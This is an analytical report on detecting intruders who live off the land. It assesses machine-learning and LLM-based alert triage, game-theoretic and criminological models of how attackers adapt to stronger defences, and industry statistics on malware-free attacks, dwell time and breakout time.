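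Vendors have sometimes made the results sound better than they were. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round, but those steps contained 174 smaller ones. Its product missed 22 of these and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm.

The larger problem is that the MITRE data do not include false alarms, so the 85.5% figure cannot be used to work out what share of a product's alerts would be true on a working network. A product could do well in such a test by alerting on nearly everything, and its customers would again face 10,000 false alerts a day.

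### How a program learns to recognise a malicious command

Researchers have tried to do better with machine learning, mostly by training programs to judge the text of the commands that people and software run. The usual method has five steps:

1. Collect examples of innocent commands from real computers, and of malicious ones from incident reports and catalogues such as LOLBAS.
2. Split each command into pieces, and replace details that vary, such as web addresses and file names, with general labels.
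3. Turn the pieces into numbers that record which ones appear and which others stand near them.
4. Train a model to find the combinations that are more common in malicious commands.
5. Give each new command a score, and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) built a detector of this kind for 16 Windows programs. Its average accuracy in the laboratory was 99.4%. In a further test it flagged all 83 malicious commands, some of which it had seen in training, while Microsoft's Defender caught 8. Stamp then ran it on live commands from a partner organisation's customers. It raised far more false alarms than he had expected, which he attributed to the base rate. He recommended that such a detector not raise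 alerts directly, or at least not without further filtering.

High accuracy in the laboratory therefore means little unless the researchers also report results at a very low false-alarm rate, and those results can depend heavily on the training data. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) tests a detector for commands that make a victim's computer connect out to the attacker and accept instructions. At one false alarm per 100,000 innocent commands, the detector caught 99.94% of the attacks when its training data included many artificial variations of each one, but 7.12% when it didn't.

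SENTINEL, a detector that Shoeb and colleagues published in September 2026, analyses each command in four ways. A language model represents the command's meaning. A second network reads it character by character to detect commands that an attacker has disguised. A third part considers up to five commands from the same hour together to detect suspicious sequences. The fourth is trained only on innocent commands and flags any that don't resemble them. SENTINEL combines the four results into a single verdict.

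The researchers used 7,049 commands, of which 436 were malicious. More than half of the innocent ones came from six months of logs from 50 office workstations, and the rest from published scripts and automated tasks. For the main test they set aside 50 commands that Microsoft and CISA had attributed to Volt Typhoon and matched them with 50 innocent commands that used the same tools. SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious commands and correctly passed 90% of the innocent ones. The language model alone caught only 58% of the malicious commands, though it had scored over 99% on the ordinary validation data.

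Half the commands in the test were malicious, a far higher share than on a real network. SENTINEL wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 innocent commands, and at that rate a network with 10 million events would have a million false alarms a day. The true figure would probably be lower, because the researchers chose innocent commands that were easy to confuse with malicious ones. They also report that SENTINEL caught 81.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is close to the detector in the worked example. But the validation data contained only about 990 innocent commands, so 0.1% amounts to a single false alarm. That is too small a sample to show whether SENTINEL could reach a rate of 1.8 per million.

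Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested SENTINEL on the full records of a large organisation, and that its one-hour window would miss stages of an attack that are days or weeks apart, as Volt Typhoon's were. Removing the part that compares commands within the hour lowered accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test by only 2 points, whereas removing the part that analyses commands character by character lowered it by 5.6 points. SENTINEL's advantage thus came more from recognising disguised commands than from tracking an intruder's overall activity, so it would help less against an intruder who types ordinary commands.

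*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google runs on its own network. Loose rules first discard the plainly irrelevant events. A small model then scores the rest, and people investigate the events that score highest. A language model wrote the first training data, producing 10,000 malicious and 10,000 innocent examples for each kind of attack in about 20 minutes. Google then adds analysts' verdicts on real cases to the training data.

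The researchers tested the model on a year of Google's investigation tickets, which included confirmed incidents and innocent activity that closely resembled attacks. The tickets are a harder and more realistic test than a laboratory dataset, but they exist only where something attracted attention, so they leave out ordinary traffic and any intruder nobody noticed.

The results from the live network are more informative. The living-off-the-land detector takes in about 6 billion events a day. The rules reduce these to 2,000, and the model reduces them to fewer than one. After the system removes duplicates, analysts receive 0.15 tickets a day, or about one a week, so a detector can run at full scale without overwhelming them. However, the number is low partly because Momeni and colleagues set the model's threshold to produce as many tickets as the analysts want. They do not report how many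 attacks the live system misses. They also do not report what share of the living-off-the-land tickets were real, because that detector was too new for their long-run figures.

They do give such a figure for reverse shells. Over a year of commands from Google's logs, a model that learned daily from analysts' verdicts found 53 real cases and raised 30 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its alerts were true. A model trained only once found 43 and raised 107 false alarms. Some detectors can evidently work on a real network despite the base rate. But a reverse shell is fairly distinctive, unlike a remote desktop session opened by an administrator's account.

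### Does it help if AI reads every log?

A language model might be able to look at each event in context, which an overworked analyst can't do. Cost rules this out only on the largest networks. In the trials reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), each call to a model covered up to 25 events and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At those prices, reading all 10 million events in the worked example would cost very roughly $320 to $3,600 a day, which a large company could afford. Reading the 6 billion events that Google's detector handles would cost about $190,000 to $2.2 million a day. Momeni and colleagues considered even much smaller language models impractical at their volumes.

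Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) describes a 2026 benchmark that comes close to the idea of reading everything. AI agents must search raw Windows logs, with no hints, to find when the malicious events happened. The leading models failed badly. Newer ones may do better, as AI systems improved quickly during 2026.

Most designs therefore use conventional software to pick out suspicious events and let the language model review only those. Canale tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, based on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The language model reviewed 0.02% of about 420,000 events a day. It removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found disappeared from the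 analysts' queue.

If those rates carried over to the worked example, the 10,000 false alerts would fall to about 1,000 and the 18 true ones to between 9 and 12. Only about 1% of the remaining alerts would be true, and analysts would never see between a third and half of the original true ones.

Canale got better results by improving the stages before the model. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the software found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems when it combined evidence about linked people, devices and services, compared with 62% without the links. In the complete design, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the language model reviews the rest. This design found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57% in a second set of simulations.

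These figures probably overstate how well the design works. The simulated company logged everything and knew which device belonged to whom, and it suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company of that size. The design also depended on earlier examples of similar attacks. It detected 88% of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of the types he had held back.

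*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to dismiss each alert. Five common ways of organising the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. In the paper's own design, one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. This design looks like a major advance, as it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

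The mix of alerts makes this result much less relevant to stolen credentials. About 18% of the alerts came from the attack, and nearly all of those recorded someone scanning a web server from outside. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. More realistic data is becoming available. For example, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) released records of analysts' step-by-step investigations in working organisations.

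The five ordinary designs failed because an agent that searched for related activity and found nothing tended to treat this as evidence that the alert was harmless. In such cases, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. An intruder who leaves few traces on a network that keeps few logs will cause many empty searches. Tsegai and colleagues show that a better design can reduce this error, at least for the attacks in their test.

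Canale also ran his detection software on more than a billion real login records, collected over 58 days at Los Alamos National Laboratory while a red team was at work. These data closely match the problem of valid accounts. An obvious sign of lateral movement is an account logging in to a machine it has never used before, but on this network such logins triggered the software's baselines 32,000 times a day, and nearly all were innocent. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the software caught the red team with only one alert, which covered 19 of the team's 169 recorded actions. The software had only login records and no information about who owned each machine, so it might do better on a network with fuller records.

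## In theory, does a stronger defence make attackers louder or quieter?

An intruder has to take many actions, and each gives defenders a chance to notice. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder to begin responding, and that discovery becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads. He was replying to security practitioners, who often say that an intruder needs only one weak victim to compromise a whole organisation.

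In a simple model, a route through a network takes *n* steps, and defenders detect each step independently with probability *p*. The attacker then completes the route unseen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker who knows these odds picks the route with the best chance of staying hidden. The figures in the example below are invented for illustration.

At first, the malware route takes 10 steps, each with a 2% chance of detection, so defenders detect the attacker 18% of the time. The route through built-in tools has a 1% chance of detection per step, but it takes 25 steps because the attacker has to find passwords and machines by hand. Defenders would detect the attacker on this route 22% of the time, so the attacker chooses malware.

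The defender then buys better EDR, which raises detection on the malware route to 10% a step, or 65% overall. The attacker switches to built-in tools, so the overall chance of catching them rises only from 18% to 22%.

Next, the defender restricts movement and adds baselines, so that the quiet route takes 60 steps, each with a 3% chance of detection. The total chance of detection on that route reaches 84%. But if nothing else changes, the attacker goes back to malware, where the chance is 65%. To get the full 84%, the defender has to make the malware route at least as risky. Restricting movement would probably help, since malware also has to spread. If the malware route grew to 20 steps, its chance of detection would be 88%, and the attacker would stay with built-in tools.

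| Defences | Malware route | Built-in-tool route | Attacker chooses | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18% | 22% | Malware | 18% |
| Better EDR | 65% | 22% | Built-in tools | 22% |
| Quiet route also hardened | 65% | 84% | Malware | 65% |
| Both routes lengthened | 88% | 84% | Built-in tools | 84% |

Actual detection always equals the lower of the two routes' figures. Hardening therefore makes attackers much louder only when no easy, quiet route remains. Money spent hardening any route except the quietest is largely wasted against an attacker who can choose between them.

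In the model, hardening can't make an attacker who always takes the least detectable route harder to detect, because making some routes more detectable never lowers the detectability of the quietest one available. Hardening can make an attacker quieter only if they had been passing up a quieter route.

Attackers may pass up the quieter method because it takes more time and work. Suppose an intrusion with built-in tools took 25 steps, each with a detection risk of only 0.5%, or 12% overall. A crew in a hurry might still prefer malware that took 10 steps and carried an overall risk of 18%. Better EDR would then push them onto the slower route, and their risk of detection would fall from 18% to 12%. A stronger defence could also make attackers quieter if they don't know what gives them away until it catches them.

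### The cost of changing methods

In his 2013 "Pyramid of Pain", the security specialist David Bianco ranked six kinds of evidence by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders start to detect them. From least to most trouble, they are file fingerprints, network addresses, domain names, traces left on machines or in traffic, tools, and the attacker's whole way of working.

Attackers can change a file's fingerprint with almost no effort, but changing a tool takes much more. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014) describes a team of defenders who encountered the same tool for over a year. The attackers could easily alter the part that handled network traffic, but the defenders eventually found a distinctive signal in a part that stayed the same. To continue, the attackers would have needed a new tool and time to test it and train people to use it. At the top of the pyramid, the attackers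 have to retrain. Bianco argued that retraining repeatedly takes so much effort that they have to question whether to go on attacking.

If he is right, attackers will adapt at the easiest level that works, and defenders should force them to adapt at the hardest. Adapting at the lower levels is also getting easier. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI to change scripts, domains and fake sign-in pages automatically, so that nearly every attack looks new.

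Intruders who live off the land leave little to detect at the lower levels, so defenders have to work at the top level, where intruders resemble administrators. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) developed a method for writing detections at this level. They look for events that occur however an attacker carries out a technique, then exclude innocent cases using details the attacker can't easily fake. They acknowledge a trade-off between making detections hard to evade and keeping false alarms low, and they left living off the land for future work.

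The pyramid's ranking is based on experience, not on measurements of how hard each change is for attackers. It also describes the difficulty of changing methods, which a group faces only if it hasn't already changed them. For example, better malware detection would do little to hinder Volt Typhoon, which had learned to work mostly without malware.

### When the intruder knows what is watched

The 84% figure assumes that the 60 steps are independent, which is least likely to hold for an intruder who has studied the defences. Suppose the 3% risk per step arises because sensors catch everything on 3% of the machines and nothing elsewhere. An intruder who moves at random will probably reach a monitored machine within 60 steps, but one who has learned where the sensors are may never trip one, however long the route. If half of all intruders know where the sensors are and avoid them, defenders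 catch 42% of intruders instead of 84%.

Intruders do learn about their targets' defences. Volt Typhoon studied its victims' security before breaking in, and CISA's red team read the security staff's email at Organisation A.

Game theorists, who study how opponents should act when each one's best move depends on the other's, include what the attacker knows about the defence in their models. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models a defender who places sensors in a network at random intervals and an attacker who may take several steps between placements. It considers an attacker who knows the defender's strategy, one who knows nothing about it, and one who correctly estimates where sensors are likely to be.

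Randomness partly solves the defender's problem. If the sensors move to a fresh 3% of machines before each of the intruder's steps, knowing the policy doesn't help the intruder, whose risk is again 3% a step and 84% over the route. Many security games assume an attacker who knows the odds but not the current arrangement. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) disputes this assumption, arguing that a real attacker may watch the defender's past moves and act before the policy changes.

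### Giving up, waiting or striking early

Besides choosing between routes, an attacker can also do less. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, accepts that intruders are harder to detect when they stay briefly and take little data, but points out that both limits are good for the defender. This reasoning works well for theft but is weaker for pre-positioning, where the intruder needs little data and can keep access through short, infrequent visits.

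An attacker might also give up. Van Dijk et al. (2013) analysed a game called FlipIt that shows when this makes sense. Two players compete to control something, such as a server. Either can seize it at any time by spending resources on a move. A defender's move might be a password reset or a clean rebuild. A player learns who was in control only by moving (*BG-FlipIn*, 2025).

Suppose the defender resets a server every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 60, with no coordination between the two. A break-in lasts 15 days on average, until the next reset, so the attacker has control for a quarter of the time. If 8 days of control are enough to justify the effort of breaking in, the attacker comes out ahead. If the defender resets every 10 days instead, a break-in lasts only 5 days on average and isn't worth the effort, however often the attacker tries, so the attacker does better to leave.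 Van Dijk et al. also conclude from their analysis that aggressive play can drive an opponent out of the game. They add that this is practical for a defender only if each move takes few resources.

The defender in this example never detects anything, but frequent resets remove quiet and noisy intruders alike, so they make stealth less valuable. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets and to the regular replacement of cryptographic keys.

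However, basic FlipIt has a single resource, and one move wins it back completely. In a real network, an intruder with a second account or a hidden back door would still have access after a password reset. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey, found 26 game-theoretic studies of advanced, persistent attackers. Some build on FlipIt, while others follow an attack through successive stages, which is closer to lateral movement. In both, the researchers assume costs and rewards and use them to work out what a rational attacker should do.

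Instead of leaving, an attacker who already has access might wait for the right moment, or use the access before losing it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice with two probabilities. *P* is the chance that a hidden means of attack survives another year if the attacker leaves it unused, and *S* is the chance that it survives being used. The attacker waits until the stakes reach some threshold. If *q* is the chance that they reach it in a given year, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* the value today of a unit of gain next year, then the access is worth

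*qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

The attacker chooses the threshold that maximises this value. A high *P* favours waiting, because the access will probably still be there later. A high *S* favours using the access even when little is at stake, because the attacker can probably use it again.

Access held for sabotage has a low *S*, because a blackout would prompt a search for its cause. Suppose that *S* is 0, *w* is 0.9, and each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, where 32 represents a war. If unused access is certain to survive, the attacker does best to wait for 32, and the access is worth 21.3. If defenders find and remove half of all unused footholds each year, the attacker does best to strike at 8 or above, and the access is worth 12.0.

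So better hunting for intruders nearly halves the value of a foothold. But in a year when the foothold still exists, the chance that the attacker uses it rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2. Hardening makes this attacker louder, but in a way no defender would want. In the formula, the stakes vary by chance, but a government planning a war would partly control its own timing and might keep waiting despite the risk of losing access.

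Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because a capable attacker may be saving its access for when the stakes are higher.

An attacker who is ready to strike may no longer care about being discovered. Suicide terrorism is a rough parallel, because the attacker accepts certain loss. *Suicide attacks and hard targets*, which uses worldwide data from 1970 to 2016, found that militants used suicide attacks more often against hard targets than against others, and more successfully. When an intruder needs only minutes to do damage, detection helps only if defenders can respond in that time.

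### What research on burglary and terrorism adds

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26% of the comparisons. The opposite effect, called "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among unprotected targets, appeared in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

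A breakdown in Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, is less reassuring for network defenders:

| What might change | Comparisons | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion is about as common as displacement overall only because so many of the comparisons concern place. In the other four categories combined, displacement appeared in 28% of comparisons and diffusion in 17%. The shift from malware to built-in tools is a change of method, and in that category displacement was nearly twice as common as diffusion, though there were only 11 cases of displacement and 6 of diffusion.

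A defence can still work when attackers change their methods. Where gates closed off the backs of houses, burglars gradually turned to other ways in, including the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers research published up to March 2021. Displacement appeared in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and diffusion in 30 of 33. CREST concludes that diffusion is the more likely outcome. But fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion, and researchers may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

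One case in the CREST review closely resembles the theft of valid accounts. Tighter security at the port of Rotterdam made legitimate access more valuable to criminals. Port employees then became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or giving traffickers information and access cards.

Guerette gives two reasons why unprotected targets benefit. Offenders don't know how far the new defences extend, and they may overestimate the effort that crime now requires. An attacker might similarly avoid a small utility because it might have new sensors. But careful reconnaissance reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Diffusion also happens more directly on networks, because a victim who discovers an intrusion can give others file fingerprints to search for.

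State hackers differ from burglars in ways that make displacement more likely. Guerette says that casual offenders tend to give up, while career criminals are more willing to look for new opportunities and learn new skills. Offenders also prefer familiar places near their earlier crimes, which limits how far burglary moves. State hackers are paid to keep trying and can reach a distant network as easily as a nearby one. If they are ordered to break into a particular port or military base, they can't switch to an easier target, so changing their method may be their main option.

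Terrorists are a closer comparison because many of them also have political aims and persistent organisations. The evidence on them is mixed:

- Hsu and McDowall studied the hardening of aviation and American diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. They found that attacks on those targets did not become deadlier, according to University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017).
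- Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 did not displace attacks to American targets abroad.
- The same researchers later found that the attacks abroad had become deadlier. In Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, the share that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was only 18 points.
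- Onder (2024) argues that armed groups fighting inside their own country respond to hardening by attacking softer targets or nearby places.

The wars that followed 2001 make it hard to attribute the increase in deadliness to hardening. Still, the studies suggest that committed attackers don't always move to the next target, and that counting attacks can miss how the attacks themselves are changing.

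Measurement is the main obstacle to applying any of these rates to hacking. Burgled households usually notice, but some of Volt Typhoon's victims learned of the intrusion only when the FBI arrived. Guerette cautions that studies may undercount displacement when offenders move to crimes that people rarely detect or report, and a shift toward stealthier intrusions would be a change of this kind. The 22% figure for changes of method therefore can't serve as an estimate for state hackers, and may not even be a useful lower bound.

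### Three explanations for the same data

Suppose investigators report that a growing share of the intrusions they find involve no malware. Intruders may have adapted by becoming quieter, or defences may have stopped the noisy intruders and left the quiet ones. The reported share can also rise when intruders haven't changed, because quiet intrusions often go uncounted and investigators may have become better at finding them.

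These are hard to tell apart. In an invented example, 60 intruders use malware and 60 use only built-in tools. Investigators find 30 of the first group and 10 of the second.

| What happens | Malware intruders (found) | Quiet intruders (found) | Quiet share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 (30) | 60 (10) | 25% |
| Adaptation: 30 switch to built-in tools | 30 (15) | 90 (15) | 50% |
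| Selection: defences stop 40 malware users | 20 (10) | 60 (10) | 50% |
| Counting: investigators find half of the quiet ones | 60 (30) | 60 (30) | 50% |

The reported share doubles in each case, but the defender's position is very different. With adaptation, there are 50% more quiet intruders than before. Selection reduces the total number of intruders by a third, and no more of them are quiet than before. In the last case, the intruders haven't changed and the defender has improved.

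The total number of cases found also differs (30, 20 and 60), but in practice this difference would be hard to interpret because the number of attacks changes from year to year. Following the same group before and after a defence improves gives better evidence of adaptation. Guerette similarly uses "displacement" in ordinary crime only for offenders who change what they do in order to continue, and treats the arrival of new offenders as "replacement".

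Undercounting can also hide a real move toward stealth. If the 60 quiet intruders in the example became half as likely to be found, investigators would find 5 instead of 10. The quiet share of known cases would fall from 25% to 14%, and intruders would appear to be getting noisier.

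## Do industry figures show intruders becoming quieter?

The best academic measurement of living off the land, the 2021 study by Barr-Smith and colleagues, covers only malware. The researchers obtained VirusTotal behaviour reports for about half of their nearly 32 million files. VirusTotal runs suspicious files on an isolated machine and records what they do. A file counted as living off the land if it launched a built-in tool at least once.

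The 9.41% average covers six collections of ordinary malware, whose shares ranged from 5.42% to 12.72%. The share among legitimate programs was 2.05%. The higher figure for advanced groups, 26.26%, comes from samples that the researchers took from published threat reports, so it covers malware that investigators had caught and chosen to write about. The count also includes mundane uses. Advanced malware launched a network-testing utility more often than any other tool, and malware often runs that utility just to create a short delay.

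A study of malware samples cannot count intrusions without malware, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and works through remote desktop leaves no sample to collect. If half of all hacking groups stopped using malware, their samples would stop arriving, and the 9.41% figure might even fall. Barr-Smith and colleagues excluded human operators from their study. They call their figures a lower bound because some malware does nothing when it detects a test machine.

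The study also does not show a trend, because the collections date from different periods. Its closest evidence of one is a comparison of two programs by the hacking group Turla, in which the 2018 program used more built-in tools than the 2014 one.

### What the security companies count

Security companies do see intrusions that people carry out by hand, and two of them have published yearly figures for long enough to compare. CrowdStrike reports the share of its detections that were "malware-free". Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, reports the median dwell time in the cases it investigates.

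| Year | Malware-free share of detections (CrowdStrike) | Median dwell time (Mandiant) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40% | 56 days |
| 2020 | 51% | 24 days |
| 2021 | 62% | 21 days |
| 2022 | 71% | 16 days |
| 2023 | 75% | 10 days |
| 2024 | 79% | 11 days |
| 2025 | 82% | 14 days |

The malware-free shares up to 2024 come from CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2025), and the last one comes from its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). The series has several problems, although it appears to show a steady move toward stealth.

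CrowdStrike's publications date the early figures differently. A press release (CrowdStrike, 2020) gave 40% for 2018 and 51% for 2019, each a year earlier than in the later chart. The publications also describe the percentages differently. The 2020 release refers to attacks and the later chart to detections, while the *2024 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes the 75% for 2023 as a share of "attacks to gain initial access". One intrusion can cause many detections, so a share of attacks is not the same as a share of detections.

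"Malware-free" is also broader than it sounds. SC Media's *CrowdStrike report* (2020) says that CrowdStrike then counted an attack as malware-free if its initial stage wrote no file to disk. That includes attacks using malware that runs only in memory. It could also include an attack in which a criminal logs in with a stolen password and installs ransomware an hour later.

Even a share measured the same way every year would not show how the number of quiet intrusions changed. CrowdStrike's series implies 150 detections with malware for every 100 without it in 2019, and 22 for every 100 in 2025. Malware detections could have fallen by 85% while malware-free detections stayed level, or malware-free detections could have grown almost sevenfold while malware detections stayed level. The share also depends on what CrowdStrike monitors. The company now sells protection for cloud services and user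 identities as well as for endpoints, and an intruder in a cloud account often has no machine on which to install malware. The more such accounts CrowdStrike monitors, the higher its malware-free share will tend to be, even if no attacker changes methods.

Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the data in its latest *Threat Hunting Report* as proprietary, and its method note says that some statistics may cover only selected dates within the period. In an older CrowdStrike casebook, based on the company's incident investigations, fileless and malware-free attacks made up 66% of the total, which shows how much the figure depends on which cases are counted.

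Bitdefender, another security company, reported a similar-looking figure in The Hacker News (2025). It said it had analysed 700,000 incidents from its own platform and found built-in tools in 84% of the high-severity ones. The share was 85% among customers of its monitoring service. Bitdefender examined the whole chain of commands in each incident, so an incident counted if a built-in tool was used even once. A Windows utility for configuring networks appeared in a third of the major attacks.

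The platform decided which incidents were severe, as TechTarget's *News brief* points out. If suspicious use of built-in tools raises an incident's severity score, part of the 84% comes from the scoring. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside a comparable one for harmless activity, like the 2.05% that Barr-Smith and colleagues found for legitimate software. Bitdefender did find PowerShell in use at 97.3% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bitdefender report finds 84% of major attacks now involve legitimate tools* (2025). Because the 84% is a single snapshot, it can't show change over time.

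The figures of 9%, 82% and 84% aren't comparable because they measure different things, as two examples show. Suppose a criminal logs in with a stolen password, uses a built-in tool to open the firewall and then installs ransomware. Bitdefender would count the incident if its platform rated it severe. CrowdStrike could have called it malware-free under the 2020 definition. Barr-Smith and colleagues would have had only the ransomware file, and would have counted it only if the file itself launched a built-in tool. Now suppose an intruder signs in to a cloud mailbox with a stolen password and copies the messages. CrowdStrike could count that as malware-free, but Bitdefender would have no Windows tool use to find, and Barr-Smith and colleagues would have no sample to examine.

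Both companies have a commercial interest in these numbers. CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders who don't use malware, and Bitdefender's researchers followed their 84% figure by recommending the company's own product for restricting built-in tools. That interest affects which counts become headlines, though it doesn't make them false. In TechSpective's *Hackers Don’t Need Malware Anymore, and That Changes Everything* (2026), the industry analyst Richard Stiennon warns that the most determined attackers still use unknown flaws and custom malware. Google's researchers identified 714 new malware families in 2025, up from 632 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

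### Dwell time fell for a decade, then rose

For most of Mandiant's history, defenders found intruders faster over time, the opposite of what one would expect if intruders were getting better at hiding. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 416 days in 2011, according to Intelligent CIO, and 146 days in 2015, according to *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016). By 2023 it had fallen to 10 days. Mandiant (2025) described the rise to 11 days in 2024 as the first since it began publishing M-Trends, its annual report, in 2010.

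Better detection explains only part of the long fall in dwell time. Security MEA's *FireEye releases FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2020 report* (2020) reports that Mandiant also credited the growth of ransomware and cryptocurrency mining when the median dropped from 78 days to 56 in 2019. Mandiant gave a similar explanation for the drop to 24 days in 2020, according to CISO MAG. Ransomware crews reveal themselves when they demand payment, which ends the dwell time. In 2025, the attacker notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases.

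The mix of cases can also swing a single year's figure. In 2021 the median for the Asia-Pacific region fell from 76 days to 21, while in the Americas it stayed at 17, according to HITB's *Mandiant* (2022). Defenders across a whole region are unlikely to have improved that much in twelve months.

The recent rise in median dwell time, from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, is modest, and it looks odd once the cases are split by who discovered them. In 2024 the median was 10 days when the victim's own staff found the intrusion, 26 when an outsider such as the police reported it, and 5 when the attacker announced it (Google Cloud, 2025). In 2025 the first two fell slightly, to about 9 and 25 days, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Victims' own staff also found a larger share of the intrusions, 52% instead of 43%.

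This is possible because the overall median depends on how the cases are distributed, which the subset medians don't show. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes slightly fewer intrusions discovered within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months. Mandiant attributes the change largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who obtain remote jobs under false identities. Espionage cases and IT worker cases each had a median dwell time of 122 days.

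A small change in the mix is enough. Suppose nine intrusions last 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 60 and 122 days, which gives a median of 11. If the next year brings one fewer 2-day case and one more 122-day case, the median becomes 14, although no intruder has become any quieter. The mix of attackers in Mandiant's data did change in this direction. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the threat clusters it observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. (A threat cluster is a set of activity that analysts think belongs together, so these aren't shares of intrusions.)

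Mandiant thinks stealth contributed. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the company links the longer cases to groups that use only the tools available in the victim's network, imitate administrators and remove evidence. This describes living off the land fairly well, but it fits the North Korean workers less well, since their employers gave them their accounts. Some of the longest cases also involve custom malware. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers place on appliances that can't run EDR, averaged 393 days.

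Mandiant has published no comparable espionage figure for 2011, so it is unclear whether spies have become more patient. Still, 122 days is less than a third of the median for all its cases that year, so even the slow intrusions that Mandiant investigates now come to light much sooner than a typical one did then.

Dwell time is also a weak measure of stealth because it covers only intrusions that somebody eventually finds. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is found in 2028 will enter the figures for 2028. Better hunting can therefore raise the median for a while, as defenders uncover old intrusions they would previously have missed. CrowdStrike's discovery of Volt Typhoon at a customer after almost six months would have had this effect.

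The start date of an intrusion is uncertain too. CrowdStrike's casebook measures dwell time from the first evidence of a compromise, so an intruder who deletes the early logs may appear to have arrived later and stayed for less time. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how a year-long intrusion began.

### Criminals have become faster

CrowdStrike's average breakout time was 62 minutes in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest case in each year took 2 minutes 7 seconds, 51 seconds and 27 seconds. All these figures are for criminal groups, so they don't describe hackers like Volt Typhoon. CrowdStrike correctly calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) wrongly reports this as a 65% reduction in time. The average time fell by 40%, whereas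 a 65% reduction would have brought it down to about 17 minutes.

An average breakout time also leaves out intruders who never move beyond the first machine. CrowdStrike describes a group that phoned a victim, gained remote access and created a backdoor account in under four minutes, all on one machine. Intruders in cloud services can often reach what they want without lateral movement.

Mandiant measures speed differently, by how quickly criminals who specialise in breaking into networks pass the access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial break-in, so the drop reflects closer cooperation between criminals more than faster manual work.

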